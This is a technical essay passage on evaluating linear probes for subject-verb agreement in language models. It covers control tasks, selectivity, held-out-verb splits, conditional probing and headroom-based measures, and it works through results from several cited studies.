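The linear probe may predict that the verb has the same number as the last noun. A single direction in the vectors can separate singular nouns from plural ones, so the probe can do this without memorising a list. That direction doesn't help predict random labels, so the control score is low and selectivity is high, even though the probe never uses the subject. Selectivity therefore does not detect the nearest-noun shortcut, which is the main concern in number prediction.

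On the balanced templates, the last word gives no information about the true label. So although the probe could easily have memorised random labels, its 92% score must come from something other than the last word.

A study of agreement needs both a control task, which measures how well a probe can store arbitrary labels, and a lexical baseline, which measures how well particular words predict the true labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise calls for two comparisons when detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. These are a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

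In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend that probing studies report control tasks, and write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. This criterion is too lenient for agreement. The linear probe on ordinary text would pass with a selectivity of 32 points, even though its vectors encode the number of a noun that is not necessarily the subject.

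### The objection that a lookup table is the best solver

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but reject random labels. They point out that the best solver of a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. It works like the last-word baseline, including the fallback for new words, but the labels it stores are random. Its accuracy is

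1 − u × e,

where u is the share of test words that did not occur in training and e is the error rate of always giving the most common label. With u = 0.20 and e = 0.33, the table scores 0.934.

The table's score on random labels depends only on how many test words it has stored and how common the most frequent label is. Its score on true labels also depends on how well the last word predicts the verb's number.

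Pimentel and colleagues conclude that control tasks are trivial and unlike natural language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The same objection applies to agreement, since either *is* or *are* can follow *cabinet*. One reply is that a test of memorising ought to be solvable by memorising. But the objection does weaken selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so a selectivity of 28 points does not mean that 28 points of the probe's accuracy come from grammar.

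Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorising, since knowing a language includes learning words, such as the plural *children*, that no general rule produces. The reply is that it matters whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. If the language model learned that *children* is plural, its vectors can reflect this, but if the probe learned it from labelled examples, the knowledge is in the probe's weights. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction on information-theoretic grounds and recommend using the most accurate probe available.

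The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer often tagged the singular name *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* as a plural. The linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the more flexible probe combined the plural ending with other evidence that the word was a name. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more flexible probe was more accurate overall, so it was less likely to mislead. The two probes' overall accuracy differed by 0.1 points, which is weak support for either position.

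Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions as an alternative to control tasks. A control function reduces each contextual vector to information about the word type alone, which makes it a lexical baseline. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two methods should still favour similar probes if both use cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a probe gives to the right labels. In its English experiments, the correlation between Hewitt and Liang's criterion, which uses accuracy, and Pimentel and colleagues' criterion, which uses cross-entropy, was only 0.16. But the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the control-task criterion had a correlation of just 0.13, so much of the disagreement over which probe to choose may come from the scoring measure. The two methods are still not interchangeable for agreement, because they test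 different things.

### The representation also affects the control score

Another objection is to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. If that were true, control accuracy should stay roughly the same when the language model changes. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by resetting GPT-2's weights to random values.

They compared two ordinary probes with a method based on prompting, in which they froze GPT-2 and trained a sequence of vectors to place before the input so that GPT-2 itself produced the part-of-speech label.

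| Method | Trained GPT-2: real task | Trained GPT-2: control task | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real task | Random GPT-2: control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the weights were random, and for prompting it almost vanished. The score therefore depends on both the method and how easily it can extract word identity from the model's vectors. Prompting ranks last of the three methods by selectivity, but first if a good method should fail on a model that has learned nothing.

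Hewitt and Liang's own results already suggested this, since the same linear probe had control scores from 65.2% to 75.7% on different vectors. They also stress that accuracy depends on the probe and the representation together. Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same vectors. But it can rise from one layer or model to another merely because word identity is harder to extract, even if the probe is no better at predicting the verb's number.

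The size of this effect varies. Wang and colleagues found that control scores changed very little during Pythia's training, starting from a nearly random model. They trained their probes for ten passes through the data, while Li, Cotterell and Sachan used one, which may explain part of the difference.

### When selectivity is negative

Selectivity is negative when a probe predicts the random labels more accurately than the real ones. This happened in one of Hewitt and Liang's experiments, where a probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence's syntactic tree. The control task randomly assigned each word type to point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. Given the 92.3% accuracy on the real task, this negative selectivity does not imply that the vectors contained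 no information about the tree.

Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity throughout the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B on two syntactic tasks:

- **Dependency length** is the distance and direction from a word to its parent in the tree, in nine classes.
- **Dependency depth** is the number of links from a word to the root of the tree, in twelve classes.

Both properties depend heavily on context, and the same word can be at different depths in different sentences. A linear probe can easily recover the word's identity from Pythia's vectors, so it does better on random labels that depend only on the word than on the real ones. But selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training while the control scores hardly changed, so the probes must have become better at predicting the real labels.

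The sign of selectivity can be misleading. Suppose a probe predicts depth with 40% accuracy, the most common depth accounts for 20% of the words, and the control probe scores 65%. Selectivity is −25 points, although the real probe is twice as accurate as always guessing the most common depth. To find out whether the vectors contain information about depth beyond word identity, researchers should compare the 40% with a lexical baseline. Even a score at chance would be weak evidence that the information is absent. *Excess Separability* notes that such a score shows only that a linear probe cannot recover the property at the chosen point in the model.

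Selectivity can also be misleadingly high. In another group of tasks, Wang and colleagues' probes predicted statistics such as the probability of a word given the word before it. The training and test data shared none of the words or word sequences whose statistics the probes had to predict, so the control probes could not rely on memorized values and did worse than a constant prediction. Subtracting their negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probes' own scores.

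If an agreement test used only verbs absent from the training data, a control probe whose random labels were tied to the verb could similarly do no better than guess. Selectivity would then just be the real probe's accuracy minus chance accuracy. Random labels would be unnecessary as a check on memorised verb forms, because memorising the training verbs doesn't help with new ones.

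## Testing the probe on verbs it has not seen

A held-out-verb test checks whether the probe has memorised individual words, using the task's real labels rather than random ones. Researchers remove every training sentence that contains certain verbs, train the probe on the rest, and score it on sentences with those verbs.

### What a new word blocks

Suppose the training sentences contain *likes* but not *admires*. A lookup table of verb forms has no entry for *admires*, so its prediction for that verb is a guess. A linear probe may do better, because it scores a vector x with a weighted sum, w · x + b. If x is the vector of *likes* and x + d is the vector of *admires*, their scores differ only by w · d. Verbs with similar meanings and endings tend to have similar vectors, so d is often small, and the probe's score for *admires* is then close to its score for *likes*.

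Some transfer to unseen verbs is desirable. A probe that has learned from other verbs that the ending *-s* needs a singular subject should apply that rule to *admires*. But a false rule, such as "verbs of emotion are usually wrong", would carry over just as easily.

Holding out verbs also does not exclude rules that ignore the verb's identity. A probe that compares the verb's number with that of the nearest noun can do as well on new verbs as on those in its training set. In number prediction, a table that predicts the verb's number from the last word before it works equally well whichever verb follows, so nouns should be held out instead.

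| Held out | What this blocks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | A stored label for each verb form | Comparing the verb with the nearest noun |
| Subject noun | A stored verb number for each subject | Copying the number of the first or nearest noun |
| Last word before the verb | A last-word table | Recovering the last noun's number from its vector |
| Whole sentence opening | A stored answer for each opening | Stored answers for single words, and all position rules |

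The held-out verbs are new only to the probe, because the language model has already processed them in its own training. Wei and colleagues found that BERT was less reliable on verbs that were rare in its training data. A low score on a rare held-out verb may therefore reflect a weakness of the model rather than memorisation by the probe.

### BERT with and without the template verbs

After comparing their error-detection probes with the verb-only rule, Davis and colleagues tested the probes on held-out verbs. They used only BERT, Wikipedia training data and layers 6 to 12, where the probes had beaten the rule.

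*Be* occurs 946 times in the original Wikipedia training data, far more often than any of the other 12 target verbs in Marvin and Linzen's templates. Eight of those 12 occur fewer than 30 times each. Davis and colleagues removed every training and validation sentence that contained any of these 12 verbs, then drew new sentences to restore the original size of 1,936. They also made larger training sets of 7,744 and 15,488 sentences. For each size, they compared five samples that included the template verbs with five that did not.

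They adapted the test to the 12 verbs by dropping sentences whose only verb was *be* and ignoring *be* in the others. In *The movie the security guards like is good*, for example, only *like* counted. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the first experiment.

Training on the template verbs raised F1 by at most about 0.05, and only on layers 8 to 10 with the smallest training set. It generally made no difference with the two larger sets. Davis and colleagues conclude that the information about agreement errors generalises across these verbs, though they expect worse results for verbs that were rare in BERT's own training data.

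The results with the larger sets are more informative. A probe can't memorise much about a verb from fewer than 30 examples, so removing such a verb from the smallest set changes little. If the counts grow in proportion, a verb with 29 examples in the smallest set has about 230 in the largest, and the probe still gained nothing from them.

Memorising verb forms would hardly help on these balanced templates anyway, so the experiment mainly tests whether a probe can recognise an error in a verb that was not in its training data. With BERT's vectors, it evidently can. *Is*, *are* and all verbs outside the templates remained in the training sentences, so the probe could have learned from them to compare a verb with its subject, or with the nearest noun, and then done the same with *admires*. The training data also kept any nouns that appear in the templates.

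### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave

A much larger effect of held-out verbs comes from an experiment on a different part of grammar. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, examined whether probes can recover who is understood to act in sentences like these:

- *John promised Mary to leave.* John is the one who leaves, so the subject of *promised* controls *leave*. Linguists call this subject control.
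- *John told Mary to leave.* Mary is the one who leaves, which is object control.

The answer depends on the main verb, so a list of verbs is enough to solve the task. Choosing the nearest noun works for *told* but not for *promised*.

Lu and colleagues wrote 48 items in English, Chinese and German, with eight of each type per language. They trained linear probes on the vectors of words such as *Mary* and *leave*. Both words follow *promised*, so their vectors can contain information about that verb.

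In the ordinary test, they left out one item at a time, trained on the other 47 and scored the probe on the missing one. Other sentences with *promised* stayed in the training set. In the verb-out test, each of the 32 main verbs V defined one fold, or division of the data:

- training set: all items whose main verb is not V
- test set: all items whose main verb is V

The table gives accuracy on the 24 subject-control items, averaged over three training runs, at the layer where each model did best in the ordinary test.

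| Model | One item held out | Whole verb held out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 0.986 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.750 | 0.306 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.611 | 0.153 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.625 | 0.083 |

Three runs on 24 items give 72 decisions, so Qwen3-14B's two scores differ by one decision. Its accuracy stayed above 0.9 in both tests from layer 12 to layer 25 of 40. On object-control items, holding out the verb lowered accuracy by at most 0.111 in any model.

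Lu and colleagues conclude that the probes on the six smaller models had memorised which verbs go with which answer, while Qwen3-14B represents the relation independently of the verb. The ordinary test did not reveal this difference, since two of the smaller models scored 0.917 on it.

### Why accuracy fell below chance

Memorising verbs explains why a probe would fail on a new one, but not why it would score below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The probe on Llama-3.2-1B base was right on only a quarter of the items. A score this low means the probe is systematically biased towards the wrong answer, and the design of the folds can produce this bias in several ways.

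The first problem is that holding out a verb unbalances the training labels. German has only one subject-control verb in the data, *versprach* ("promised"), which supplies 8 of the 24 subject-control items. Holding it out leaves 16 subject-control and 24 object-control items for training. A predictor that always gave the more common training label would get all eight test items wrong. The same is true of every other fold, because removing items of one type always leaves the other type in the majority. This predictor therefore scores 0, not 0.5.

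Even a very small imbalance can matter. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) generated random features and random labels, then left out one item at a time. No method can predict random labels, so the AUC should be 0.5, but logistic regression averaged 0.23. Leaving out an item with the label 1 slightly lowers the average label of the remaining items, and the classifier's predictions follow that average. Two other types of classifier scored 0.48, so the size of the effect depends on the method. Lu and colleagues' probes were also logistic regressions, but they lacked the regularisation that Austin and colleagues used, and its absence probably weakens the effect. But holding out *versprach* shifts the balance far more than holding out one item.

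German also becomes a misleading cue. Without *versprach*, all eight German items left in the training set have object control. A probe that recognises German can therefore learn to answer "object control" for every German sentence, which is wrong for all the test items in this fold. Lu and colleagues recognise that this fold requires generalisation across languages, which makes it an unusually hard test of whether the probe is memorising.

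The items in each language also share their nouns and events, so a sentence like *John told Mary to leave* can stay in the training set when *John promised Mary to leave* is in the test set. A probe that relies on the similarity between the two will give the wrong answer.

*Versprach* alone cannot explain the drop for Llama-3.2-1B base, because only eight items contain the verb and the model lost 16, going from 22 correct items to 6. Qwen3-0.6B base went from 22 to 12, and *versprach* could explain eight of those ten lost items.

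The number of verbs in each group also explains much of the contrast with object control. The subject-control items use only nine verbs: *versprach*, three Chinese verbs, *promised*, and four other English verbs that occur once each, so at least 23 of the 32 verbs must appear in the 24 object-control items. Holding out an object-control verb almost always removes just one item, as the ordinary test does, so the two tests could hardly give different results.

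This imbalance in variety suggests how memorising could produce scores below chance. A probe might learn a short list of subject-control verbs and label every other verb "object control". It would then do well on new object-control verbs and fail on almost every new subject-control verb, which is close to what happened with the small models.

Lu and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but the verb-out scores do not measure how much each probe memorised. Llama-3.2-1B base and Qwen3-0.6B base fell from the same score to 0.250 and 0.500 respectively, and the difference may come from how strongly each probe favoured "object control" when it had no useful information. In Qwen3-14B, the drop was also not largest where the probe had the most direct access to the verb. At layer 17, it was 0.139 when the probe received only the vectors of the two nouns and 0.014 when it received those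 of the second noun and the embedded verb, although the two-noun results varied considerably between runs.

Austin and colleagues' remedy would help to separate the explanations. For each test item, they remove one training item with the opposite label, which restored the AUC on random data to 0.5. For *versprach*, this would mean removing eight object-control items from the training data as well. Removing the eight German ones would leave 16 items of each type and also eliminate the misleading language cue and the near-identical sentences. An accuracy of about 0.5 on *versprach* would then support memorising, while a much higher accuracy would show that the original folds had hidden general information.

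The result for Qwen3-14B is strong because none of these obstacles lowered accuracy much. But it covers only one model, and *promised* and *versprach* have similar meanings, so they may also have similar effects on the model's vectors.

### New words and a new position in an agreement circuit

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tests agreement itself on held-out words, but uses an intervention instead of a probe. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues identified 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B that carry much of the information about the subject's number to the verb. They found these components using sentence openings such as *The guard near the doctors*, with 16 subject nouns and three pairs of verb forms (*is/are*, *was/were* and *has/have*).

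To test the circuit, they ran the model on an opening with a singular subject, but gave the circuit the activations from the same opening with a plural subject. If G is the model's average preference for the original verb form over the other one, measured as a difference in log-probability, the circuit's share of the effect is

(G before the swap − G after the swap) / (G before the swap − G with the other subject).

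With the original words, this ratio is (3.48 + 2.32) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83, so swapping the circuit's activations had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself.

| Test | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Original words | 83% |
| 13 new subject nouns | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verb forms | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | 42% |

The circuit worked almost equally well with new nouns and new verbs, so it does not depend on particular words. The model's preference for the correct verb form was weaker with the new verbs (2.19, compared with 3.48), but the circuit still accounted for most of it.

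Adding an adverb, as in *The guard near the doctors often*, halved the circuit's share. The model still clearly preferred the right verb form, so other components must have contributed more. The researchers suggest that some of the circuit's neurons may work only directly after a noun phrase. A test that only swapped in new words would have missed this limit, and a probe trained only on sentences that end in a noun may have a similar one.

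### Removing familiar items from the test

Researchers can remove test items that a lookup table would solve, instead of deleting words from the training data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) does this for 17 edge probing datasets, none of which tests agreement. In edge probing, a probe labels a word, a phrase, or a pair of words or phrases.

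They counted the test items that also occurred in the training data and had only one label there. In the three part-of-speech datasets, these made up 90% to 98% of the test items. They then scored probes on the remaining items, using the pre-trained models BERT and RoBERTa and versions of them with random weights.

On part-of-speech tagging, accuracy fell by 12% to 16% of its original value for linear probes on the pre-trained models, and by 59% to 72% for probes on the random models. On the Penn Treebank, for example, accuracy fell from about 97% to 83% for BERT and from about 66% to 25% for random BERT. Memorised words had therefore greatly inflated the random model's accuracy. Some of BERT's smaller drop may be due to harder test items, since only new words and words with more than one possible label remained.

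Filtering did not always produce a gap between BERT and random BERT. On the filtered Penn Treebank data, linear probes trained to decide whether two words are linked in a sentence's syntactic tree scored 64% with BERT and 63% with random BERT. Few of the probes' correct answers on this task came from exact repetition, and a linear probe apparently gained little from BERT's training.

The method leaves the training set unchanged, so it avoids the imbalance in Lu and colleagues' folds, and it lets researchers compare the same probe's performance on familiar and unfamiliar items. But a filter for repeated words does not remove nearest-noun cues, and a balanced set of templates may contain no items for the filter to exclude.

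### Keeping the verb constant

A third approach controls for the verb by using the same one in every condition. Chen and Chin (2026) used it to study types of clause in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They applied structural probes to 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and measured the distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause. The distance was larger in clauses like *him to eat* than in clauses like *he ate*, although the two words are one link apart in the standard syntactic tree for both.

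In the main experiment, the two types of clause followed different verbs, such as *want* and *think*, so the difference might have come from those verbs. Chen and Chin therefore repeated the comparison with *expect*:

- *What did she expect he ate?*
- *What did she expect him to eat?*

The distance was again larger in the second type at most layers in all 13 models, with a median difference between 0.19 and 0.39. The main verb is the same in both sentences, so its identity cannot explain this result. The sentences still differ in other ways, including the extra word *to* and the forms *he* and *him*.

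The control also weakened another result. In the main experiment, clauses like *he ate* had shorter distances in every model than a third type of clause, as in *What did she see him eat?* *Expect* does not allow this third type, so Chen and Chin kept verbs like *see* there. When they used *expect* for the clauses like *he ate*, the median difference kept its sign in nine models and reversed in four, so that part of the finding evidently depends on the choice of verb.

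An equivalent test for agreement errors keeps the verb form and varies the nouns:

| Sentence | Correct answer | Answer from the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| *The key to the cabinet is old* | correct | correct |
| *The keys to the cabinet is old* | error | correct |
| *The key to the cabinets is old* | correct | error |
| *The keys to the cabinets is old* | error | error |

A predictor given only *is* must give the same answer for all four sentences, so it gets two right. The nearest-noun rule also gets two right. A probe that gets all four right must use the first noun, which is the subject here. Adding sentences such as *Near the doors, the key to the cabinets is rusting*, where the subject is neither the first noun nor the nearest, would show whether the probe uses the subject or just the first noun. Unlike a held-out-verb test, this design works with a single verb, but it cannot test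 whether the probe generalises to other verbs.

### Splitting agreement data

A careful split combines these precautions. The following steps apply to both number prediction and error detection unless they mention one of them.

1. **Group verbs by their dictionary form.** *Is* and *are* belong in the same group, as do *likes* and *like*. If the training set contains *like* but not *likes*, a probe can learn from one form and apply it to the other. In number prediction, holding out *is* alone would also remove only singular examples.

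2. **Divide the verbs and nouns into training, validation and test groups.** Singular and plural forms of a noun stay together. Within each group, the same nouns should occur both as subjects and as attractors.

3. **Keep sentence openings together.** *The keys to the cabinet is* and *The keys to the cabinet are* belong in the same part of the data. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorised the opening will give the wrong answer and may score below chance.

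4. **Hold out verbs, subject nouns and openings separately before combining them.** Separate tests show which change lowers the score, and they need less data. Suppose 20% of the verbs and 20% of the nouns are in the test group, and each sentence has one verb and two nouns. If the words occur independently and equally often, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of sentences contain nothing but test words. That would leave about 570 of the 71,704 Wikipedia sentences with attractors. Templates avoid this problem because a program can generate as many sentences as the test needs.

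5. **Balance the labels again after the split.** If a held-out verb takes more examples from one label than from the other, researchers should remove the surplus from the other label too. They should also check that no language, topic or construction is left with only one label.

6. **Train a comparison probe on a set of the same size that includes the held-out words.** Davis and colleagues did this by drawing new sentences. Otherwise a lower score may only reflect the smaller training set.

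7. **Refit the lexical baselines on the same split.** A last-word table will lose most of its entries if the nouns are new, so its score will fall towards that of the most common answer. The nearest-noun rule will not be affected and becomes the more important comparison.

8. **Choose the layer on the validation verbs and report results for each test verb.** Thousands of template sentences with 12 verbs are still a sample of only 12 verbs, and an average can hide complete failure on one of them.

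9. **Add at least one new sentence pattern.** An adverb before the verb or a noun before the subject tests position rules that survive every change of vocabulary.

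## Turning the gap into a measure

After scoring a probe and its baseline on the same sentences, most researchers measure the gap by subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's. Conditional probing measures how much the model's representation improves a prediction when the baseline's input is already available. A third method divides the difference in scores by the largest difference the probe could have achieved over that baseline. The three methods can give very different results on the same data.

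### From subtraction to conditional probing

If B is the baseline's input and H the contextual representation, subtraction gives

Perf(H) − Perf(B),

where Perf is a score on the test sentences, such as accuracy. For the probe and last-word table of Wang and colleagues, the result is 0.93 − 0.847 = 0.083. Selectivity is also a subtraction, but it uses the score on random labels.

Subtraction combines what the representation adds to the baseline with what it has lost. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a representation that contains a word's part of speech only where the word's identity does not determine it. Such cases are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would score below a probe on word identity. The difference would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information that has to come from context.

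Their alternative is to train two probes and compare

Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Here [B; H] is B and H joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros as long as H. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, so any other constant would work, as would a probe trained on B alone. Because both probes receive B, the difference between their scores measures only what H adds, and H isn't penalized for lacking information that B already contains. In number prediction, B could be the static embedding of the last token before the verb, and H the contextual vector of the same token.

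The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues also estimate a conditional quantity. But as Hewitt and colleagues point out, they do so by subtraction, using one probe trained on the full representation and another trained on the reduced one.

### Usable information

Conditional probing works with any score, but its theory measures information in bits. Ordinary information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that counts only the information a reader with limited computing power can extract. In probing, this reader is a family V of probes, such as all linear classifiers.

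The uncertainty that remains after the best probe in the family has received an input R is

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y | R) for any probe f in V,

where f(y | R) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probe that gives each of two labels a probability of one half has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and one that is always certain and right has 0 bits. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

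- **Information in R:** H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)
- **Information that H adds to B:** H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. A representation that only numbered all sentences would then be as informative as BERT's, because some function in V could look up each sentence by its number. Pimentel and colleagues had stressed that no representation can contain more information about a label than the sentence itself. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, but reply that a model can make the information easier to use, and that probes should measure how usable it is.

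The result therefore depends on the family of probes. Suppose that, in an error-detection test, B contains only the verb's number and H contains only the subject's. If all four combinations of singular and plural are equally common, half the verbs are wrong, and neither B nor H alone predicts which. H adds 0 bits for a linear probe, which cannot compute a mismatch from the two numbers, but 1 bit for a probe that can multiply them.

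### An example in bits

Suppose singular and plural verbs are equally common. Half of the sentence openings end in the subject, like *The keys*, and half end in an adverb, like *The keys often*. The baseline input B is the grammatical number of the last word, which is blank for adverbs. A hypothetical representation H contains the subject's number only when the last word is an adverb.

| Probe's input | Uncertainty after *The keys* | Uncertainty after *The keys often* | Average | Accuracy |
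|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| B | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| H | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| B and H | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

B and H each contain 0.5 bits of usable information, so subtracting one from the other gives 0. Conditional probing gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits, because H supplies everything that B lacks. A linear probe is enough here because, if plural is +1, singular −1 and blank 0, it only has to add the two numbers and check the sign.

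In theory, the conditional gain is never negative, because a probe that receives both B and H can give H zero weight. It is also never smaller than the result of subtraction, because the same probe can give B zero weight. But real probes are trained on limited data, and the extra inputs can make them worse.

The gain can also be hard to distinguish from zero. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for probes that predict how sensitive a language model is to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding the model's internal vectors to a predictor raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. A baseline that used only the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, reached 0.727. Since 0.705 was not the strongest baseline available, the gain of 0.067 may be an overestimate.

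Even a clearly positive gain on agreement would not show that the representation contains the subject's number. When the last word is an adverb, encoding the number of the nearest noun would also produce a gain, so B would have to include that noun too.

### What conditional probing changed in 2021

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo and RoBERTa, using linear probes and taking each model's input layer as the baseline. They tested two sets of part-of-speech tags, the labels of syntactic links, named entities and sentiment, but not agreement. The table shows some of their results, in bits, for ELMo's two contextual layers.

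| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Label of syntactic link | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The second layer appears to contain 0.04 bits less information about part of speech than the first when the difference is measured by subtraction. The conditional difference is 0.02 bits, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the input layer already contained. Hewitt and Liang suspected something similar when they compared the same two layers.

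These differences are small. For sentiment, the conditional gain in the first layer is 0.01 bits lower than subtraction gives. The theory rules this out, so the estimation error must be about that large. But RoBERTa's twelve layers showed the same pattern. With subtraction, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers, while conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the input layer fades. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend.

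For agreement, subtraction could therefore make a late layer look poor if it has lost the identity of the last word, even if it contains the subject's number.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Neither method shows how much there was to gain. A lead of eight points is small if the baseline scores 50% and nearly the maximum if it scores 91%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a declared simple input allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

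U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg defines the reference points in terms of explained variance (R²). For a target T, a simple input O and the whole input I,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known, and E is the average over the data. A probe can score below the floor, which makes U negative. Its score is then no evidence that the representation contains more than the simple input.

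In number prediction, T is the verb's number, I is all the words before the verb, and O could be the last of those words. The table applies the formula, using accuracy and a ceiling of 1, to an invented probe score of 0.92 and to the 0.93 that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Floor | U for a score of 0.92 | U for a score of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-word table, 0.847 | 0.073 / 0.153 = 0.48 | 0.083 / 0.153 = 0.54 |
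| Most common answer, 0.669 | 0.251 / 0.331 = 0.76 | 0.261 / 0.331 = 0.79 |

The same probe recovers about half or about three quarters of the headroom, depending on the floor. A higher floor could make U negative. If a baseline that always predicts the opposite of the last noun's number scored 0.98 on these sentences, the probe's U would be (0.93 − 0.98) / 0.02 = −2.5.

With a ceiling of 1, the formula simplifies to

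U = 1 − (probe's error rate) / (baseline's error rate),

which is the net share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids. For Linzen and colleagues' full network, with the common-noun baseline as the floor, U is 0.80 over all sentences and 0.86 on those with a singular subject and an attractor as the last noun.

Floors can be far above chance on other tasks too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels of cognitive complexity. A classifier given only the words of each question was right 73% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A probe can therefore score at most 27 points above this floor, although it could score 83 points above chance.

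The share of headroom, U, has the same weakness as subtraction. In the example with *The keys often*, the floor and the probe on H both have 75% accuracy, so U is 0. Garg also defines a conditional version, which uses the score of a probe on O and H together instead of the score of the probe on H. In the example, the joint probe has 100% accuracy, so the conditional version is (1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 1. With perfect estimates, U can understate what the representation adds to the simple input but cannot overstate it.

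### Two ways to run out of headroom

Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. Both concern a hidden fact that the model has to infer, such as which noun is the subject.

- **The target no longer depends on the hidden fact.** In *The keys to the cabinets are*, both nouns are plural, so the verb is plural whichever noun is the subject. The floor rises to the ceiling, and a probe with 99% accuracy on such sentences provides no evidence that the model has found the subject.
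- **The input no longer reveals the hidden fact.** *The sheep near the barn* can continue with *is* or *are*, depending on how many sheep there are. The verb depends entirely on that number, but the words before it do not reveal it. The ceiling falls to the floor, and a probe with 50% accuracy provides no evidence that the model has failed.

Sentences with attractors help with the first problem if the floor is a nearest-noun rule, but they don't help with the second. More training data for the probe would not solve either problem.

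### When the data become less informative

Garg tested the method on a simulated meta-analysis, a task where the exact reference points are known. Small transformers combine the results of 32 studies to estimate an underlying effect. For each study, the model receives a reported effect and its sampling variance, which measures the noise due to the study's limited size. The true effects also vary between studies, and the model has to infer how much from the spread of the reported effects.

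The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision,

log Σ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²),

where σᵢ² is the sampling variance of study i and τ² the hidden variation between studies. The floor used only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also used the reported effects. Garg then changed the simulated data so that sampling noise, not variation between studies, was the main source of uncertainty. The table gives averages over five training runs, with linear probes throughout.

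| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Headroom | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Conditional gain | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Conditional gain as a share of headroom | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The conditional gain fell by almost half, but the headroom fell just as much, so the probe still recovered the same share of what was available. The smaller gain need not mean that the representation was damaged. In the exact calculation, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the reported effects carried less information about the hidden variation.

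The share can stay steady while the model's performance worsens, because U measures only what a probe can recover, not how well the model uses it. The largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold. It had been within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows the hidden variation, and it rose to about twice that estimator's error. Some of the increase may have been unavoidable, since the model never receives the hidden variation.

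A similar problem could arise when researchers compare a probe's results on short and long sentences. If long sentences contain more ambiguous openings, a smaller gain on them does not necessarily mean that the model no longer encodes the subject.

### Text-only floors for published probes

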